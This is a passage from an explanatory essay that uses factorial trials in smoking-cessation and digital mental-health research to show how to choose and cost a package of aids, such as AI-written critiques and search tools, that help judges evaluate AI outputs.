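The interactions favoured a different package. Five of the fifteen pairs interacted significantly at 16 weeks, three positively and two negatively. The strongest evidence was for a negative interaction between in-person and phone counselling (p = .002). The model's coefficients imply that about 25% of people stopped smoking with neither kind of intensive counselling, 40% with either one alone and 29% with both. As in the invented case, both main effects are positive, but the pair does worse than either component alone. Piper and colleagues suggest that the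 two kinds of counselling overlapped in content or took too much of people's time.

Nicotine gum and in-person counselling showed the opposite pattern. With both, 42.8% of people stopped smoking, compared with 31.1% and 29.1% with only one and 36% with neither. An add-one test would have made both components look slightly harmful. The interaction is 18.6 points, with a standard error of about 7.5. For a clinic offering neither, the most important comparison is 42.8% against 36%, a gap of 6.8 points with a standard error of about 5.3. The trial gives fairly good evidence that each component's effect depends on the other, and weak evidence that adding both helps.

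Piper and colleagues judged three kinds of component promising: counselling before the quit date, nicotine patch or gum before the quit date, and intensive in-person counselling. They considered the phone counselling and the longer course of medication less promising.

Some of these five interactions are probably real. If no pair interacted, fifteen tests would produce an average of 0.75 false positives, and five or more would occur less than once in a thousand trials. But only the antagonistic interaction between the two kinds of counselling would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the fifteen tests. Piper and colleagues hadn't predicted the five interactions, and they call for replication.

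Project Quit, an earlier online programme from the University of Michigan, took the same approach, testing five components in a fractional factorial design. According to *The Effectiveness of Web-Based Tailored Smoking Cessation Interventions on the Quitting Process*, the design had sixteen cells and set each component at either a high or a low level. No component was ever fully off, so even an unconfounded main effect would measure what a stronger version adds, not the effect of dropping the component.

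### When a second skill adds almost nothing

Most factorial trials in health are too small to measure an interaction well, but the RESiLIENT trial is an exception. It assigned 3,936 adults with mild depressive symptoms to twelve groups of about 328 (*Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression*, 2025). An app taught some groups one skill from cognitive behavioural therapy and others two. The trial paired one skill, behavioural activation (doing more enjoyable activities), with each of four others, which gave four overlapping two-by-two trials. The control group for the main analysis had to wait six weeks before starting.

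In one of these trials the other skill was problem solving. Measured in standard deviations of the depression score, the improvements over the waiting group after six weeks were:

- problem solving alone: 0.52
- behavioural activation alone: 0.65
- both: 0.67

If the benefits had added up, people who learned both skills would have improved by 1.17. They improved by 0.67, so the interaction is −0.50, about five times its standard error. Problem solving added 0.52 for people who learned nothing else, but only 0.02 for people who also learned behavioural activation. Its main effect, 0.27, is the average of the two. The interaction was negative in all four trials.

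Much of the overlap came from the choice of control group. Another control group filled in a weekly questionnaire on the app and learned no skill. Compared with that group, problem solving alone improved scores by 0.16 and both skills together by 0.31. Both figures are 0.36 lower than before, which implies an effect of about 0.29 for behavioural activation alone and an interaction of only −0.14, too small to distinguish from zero.

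This happens because starting any programme brings a general benefit. If the baseline is a waiting group, the measured effect of each skill taught alone includes that benefit. People taught both skills together get it only once, so the skills seem to overlap. The same could happen with oversight aids. If any extra text on the screen makes judges more careful, the measured effects of a critique and a set of quotations will each include that added care. Showing judges an equally long neutral text when an aid is off would prevent this.

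The overlap also shrank with time. By week 26, people who had learned two skills were doing slightly better than people who had learned one (by 0.08, p = .049). The app didn't introduce the second skill until the third chapter, so people had less time to practise it by week six. A team choosing a package at week six would probably teach one skill, but might teach two if it waited until week 26.

### How often components get in each other's way

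Baker, Bolt and Smith (2021), in *Barriers to Building More Effective Treatments*, examined three factorial experiments on smoking and found many negative interactions and few significant main effects. In one, which tried to motivate people who didn't yet want to quit, no component had a significant main effect, but several pairs interacted, all negatively. UW-CTRI's *To Help People Quit, Sometimes Less is More* (2021), a summary from the researchers' own centre, reports that a couple of components can work well together but that larger combinations fairly consistently reduced each component's benefit. Piper and colleagues' 2016 trial, which was not one of the three experiments, found five significant interactions, three of them positive, so the pattern is not uniform.

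Baker and colleagues considered three explanations, and each would call for a different response if it applied to oversight aids:

- **Burden.** People have limited time and attention, so each extra component gets less of both. Judges with several aids would read each one more hastily. The remedy is more time or shorter aids.
- **A shared mechanism.** Components that work in the same way can't help twice. A critique and a search tool that reveal the same invented citation overlap like this, and the team should keep the cheaper one.
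- **A tipping point.** Some people will change with a small push, while others won't change even with a large one. Suppose judges get 60 of 100 outputs right, would get ten more right with any help at all, and would fail on the other 30 whatever they had. Each aid alone then adds 10 points and both together also add 10, even if the aids have nothing in common. Further aids of the same strength are useless, and the team needs one that helps with the hardest outputs.

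Results have been less clear outside smoking research. Kaneva and colleagues found 18 projects that had used MOST for digital mental health treatments. Eight had finished a factorial trial, and four of these reported a significant interaction at some point. This is weak evidence that interactions are common, because a trial of five components has ten pairs and, for each outcome it measures, a 40% chance of at least one false positive. None of the 18 projects had stated in advance which components it expected to interact.

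Main effects were rare too. A component had a significant main effect immediately after treatment in only one of the eight trials. Kaneva and colleagues caution that a lack of differences may reflect overlapping content between components, so it doesn't prove the components are ineffective.

A factorial trial can give a team little basis for choosing a package, as in the smoking trial that Piper, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing smoking cessation pharmacotherapy and counseling for adult primary care patients*. The trial crossed four factors, including the type of medication and the type of counselling, but ran out of money after enrolling 496 of a planned 608 people. No factor had a significant main effect. One three-factor interaction was significant (p = .04), but with fifteen effects to test, it could easily be a false positive. The researchers describe the findings as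 exploratory. Kimber and Sideropoulos, in *E‐cigarette support for smoking cessation*, likewise found a promising pair, flavour advice and text messages, through an unpredicted interaction, and recommended testing whether it would recur.

### Do the chosen packages work?

The most encouraging confirmatory trial is the Wisconsin group's *A randomized controlled trial of an optimized smoking treatment* (Piper, Cook and colleagues, 2018), which assigned 623 smokers to usual care or a package based on the group's factorial trials. The package was nicotine lozenges for three weeks before the quit date, patches and lozenges for 26 weeks, three in-person and eight phone counselling sessions, and automated reminders. Usual care was ten minutes of counselling, eight weeks of patches and a referral to a telephone helpline.

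After 26 weeks, the odds of having quit smoking, confirmed by a breath test, were 2.94 times as high with the package. The package cost $7,800 per additional person who quit.

The 2018 trial is good evidence that the package works, but much weaker evidence that factorial screening is a good way to choose one. People who got the package had more medication and more counselling than people in usual care, and a package designed by experienced clinicians might have done equally well. The package also combined in-person and phone counselling, even though the two had interfered with each other in the 2016 trial. It drew on several factorial trials, and its phone sessions may have served a different purpose, but the 2018 comparison can't show whether those sessions helped.

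Kaneva and colleagues found only one confirmatory trial among their 18 projects. It tested Drink Less, an app for people who drink heavily. An earlier factorial trial had tested five components of the app with 672 people. No component stood out, so the researchers used interviews and other evidence to revise the app, adding three modules and removing one. They then compared the revised app with usual digital care in 5,602 people. The planned main analysis found no significant difference in drinking after six months, though a secondary analysis estimated that people with the app cut their drinking by two units a week more than the comparison group. Because the final app contained modules that the factorial trial had not tested, the result provides little evidence for or against factorial screening.

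A direct test of the method would randomise people between a package chosen from a factorial experiment and one chosen in another way, such as by expert judgment or by including every component. Neither confirmatory trial did this. CADIO's *Evaluation Phase* recommends returning to the preparation phase if the confirmatory trial fails and putting the package into use if it succeeds. This is sensible, but it doesn't test the screening procedure.

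### Screening thresholds and expected value

Fixed thresholds discard information. Suppose a search tool adds an estimated 3 points, with a standard error of 2, regardless of which other aids judges have. A screening rule based on significance would drop the tool (p = .13). But if the team had no prior opinion, there is about a 93% chance that the tool helps, so dropping it is a poor decision if it costs almost nothing.

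Strayhorn, Collins and Vanness (2024), in *A posterior expected value approach to decision-making in the multiphase optimization strategy*, suggest estimating the outcome of every possible package and choosing the one with the highest expected value. A Bayesian model estimates these outcomes by combining the trial's data with prior assumptions about the likely size of the effects. The team uses all the main effects and interactions, weighted by the evidence, without having to decide which are important.

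In simulated trials, this approach chose components more accurately than an automated version of the screening procedure. The advantage was consistent but modest, and both methods did much better than choosing components at random or using the whole package without screening. A team that has already used thresholds sensibly therefore has little reason to think it made a serious mistake.

Prior assumptions can decide the choice of package when results are close. In the invented example, search helps beside a critique only if the interaction is weaker than −7 points, and the estimate is −9 with a standard error of about 3. If the team assumes that interactions average zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the estimate shrinks to −5.8. Search then appears to add 0.6 points, so the team chooses both aids. If the team instead expects interactions to average −5, as experience with overlapping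 aids might suggest, the estimate becomes −7.6 and the team chooses the critique alone.

Decision analysis for intervention value efficiency (DAIVE) extends the expected-value approach to several outcomes and to costs. Strayhorn, Cleland and colleagues, in *Using Decision Analysis for Intervention Value Efficiency to Select Optimized Interventions*, developed it partly because different decision-makers want different things from a treatment. A team scales each outcome from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), gives each a weight and adds them up:

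- V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wⱼYⱼ

In *Decision-making in the multiphase optimization strategy*, Green, Smith and colleagues (2024) used DAIVE to choose a leaflet about a drug that reduces the risk of breast cancer returning. They had tested all 32 combinations of five components on 1,603 women, most of whom had never had breast cancer. The components were diagrams, information about benefits, information about side effects, answers to common concerns, and quotes from patients. They gave beliefs about the drug 100 points, knowledge 50 and satisfaction with the information 25, so the weights were roughly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

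The leaflet with detailed side effects and patient quotes had the highest value, 0.668. The leaflet with diagrams, detailed benefits and patient quotes came next with 0.654. The leaflet that included everything scored 0.607, and the most basic leaflet came last with 0.330.

The choice of leaflet depended on both the weights and the method. Among the weightings Green and colleagues tried that included all three outcomes, the side-effects leaflet stayed ahead whenever knowledge counted at least as much as satisfaction. It lost to the diagrams leaflet in the three weightings where satisfaction counted more. With knowledge as the only outcome, the best leaflet had just the detailed benefits, and with beliefs about the drug as the only outcome, DAIVE picked diagrams, benefits and quotes. The older screening procedure, applied to the same beliefs outcome in the same trial, had picked those three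 plus answers to common concerns. Green and colleagues think the difference may come from the judgment calls that screening requires when interactions point in different directions.

I would add that DAIVE's ranking is less certain than three decimal places suggest.

The model included all 31 main effects and interactions with very weak prior assumptions, so each leaflet's estimate is close to the average for the women who read it. Only 40 women received the winning leaflet and 47 the runner-up. Adding detailed benefits to the winner lowers its value from 0.668 to 0.425, which looks more like noise than a real effect of a few extra pictures. A stronger prior assumption that most interactions are small would let each leaflet's estimate draw on data from all 32 groups, as estimates of main effects do.

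### Adding costs to the oversight example

For oversight aids, a team can often replace subjective weights with money. Suppose each wrong judgment costs $5, a critique costs 2 cents, and a search takes a judge one extra minute, or 24.5 cents at Kim and colleagues' rate of pay. For 1,000 judgments, the costs are:

| Package | Wrong judgments | Cost of errors | Cost of aids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
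| Neither | 400 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Critique | 300 | $1,500 | $20 | $1,520 |
| Search | 320 | $1,600 | $245 | $1,845 |
| Both | 310 | $1,550 | $265 | $1,815 |

Search alone and both aids together each cost more than the critique alone and produce more errors. *Optimizing Interventions for Equitability* calls such options dominated and plots cost against expected outcome to find the "value efficiency frontier", the packages that achieve the most for what they cost. Here only the critique alone and the package with no aids are on the frontier.

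The decision also holds despite most of the uncertainty. At the favourable end of the confidence interval, adding search to a critique would gain 3 points and prevent 30 errors per thousand judgments. That is worth $245 only if an error costs more than about $8. But if a missed error could cost thousands of dollars, the team shouldn't discard search on this evidence. It should collect more judgments in the two cells that differ only in search.

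### What transfers to AI oversight

The most useful habit to borrow is setting the criterion for choosing a package before seeing the results. Kaneva and colleagues found that only one of the 18 projects had explicitly stated an optimization criterion. A team without one has no agreed reason to prefer the cheapest of several similar packages, and will tend to keep every aid.

Health research's practice of running a separate confirmatory test also suits oversight aids, because chance usually inflates the measured effect of the package that wins a factorial a little. In a test with new questions and the judges who will do the real work, detecting the critique's 10-point advantage over no aid would take about 700 independent judgments. If the true advantage is only 7 points, it would take about 1,400. A third group using the full set of aids would be worth adding, since it could reveal a large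 mistake in the choice of package, which a comparison with unaided judges can't do.

The timetable of this health research is too slow for testing oversight aids. Piper and colleagues enrolled their first smokers in June 2010 and published the confirmatory trial in September 2018. Nicotine gum changed little in those eight years, but an AI model that writes critiques may be replaced within months. Its successor might write critiques good enough to make search unnecessary, or produce answers with subtler errors that judges can't resolve without search. Anyone reporting that two particular aids overlap should therefore name the models involved and expect the finding to be checked again.

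Checking again is much easier here than in health research. A team can score a judge's answer at once when the question has a known solution, whereas a smoking trial has to follow people for months and loses many of them. Piper and colleagues had no smoking data for 23.7% of people at week 16 in the 2016 trial. If a team keeps its questions, software and analysis ready, it can rerun a full factorial with inexpensive AI judges whenever a model changes. With human judges, it could rerun just three cells: no aids, the current package and the next-best package.

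*Platform trial of smartphone-based cognitive–behavioural therapy* describes BEATRICE, a standing trial that succeeds RESiLIENT and will test a series of questions one after another instead of ending with a single result. An oversight team could run its tests the same way, adding new aids as they appear and retiring ones that no longer help. As in an adaptive search, it would need fresh judgments on the current package whenever it tested a new one.

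Burden is another reason a package chosen with AI judges may not suit people. AI judges don't get bored or run short of time in the same way people do, so if burden causes some of the negative interactions, AI judges may show fewer of them. The chosen package could then contain more aids than a person can use. A team that selects this way should include a smaller package in its test with people, even if the AI judges ranked it lower.
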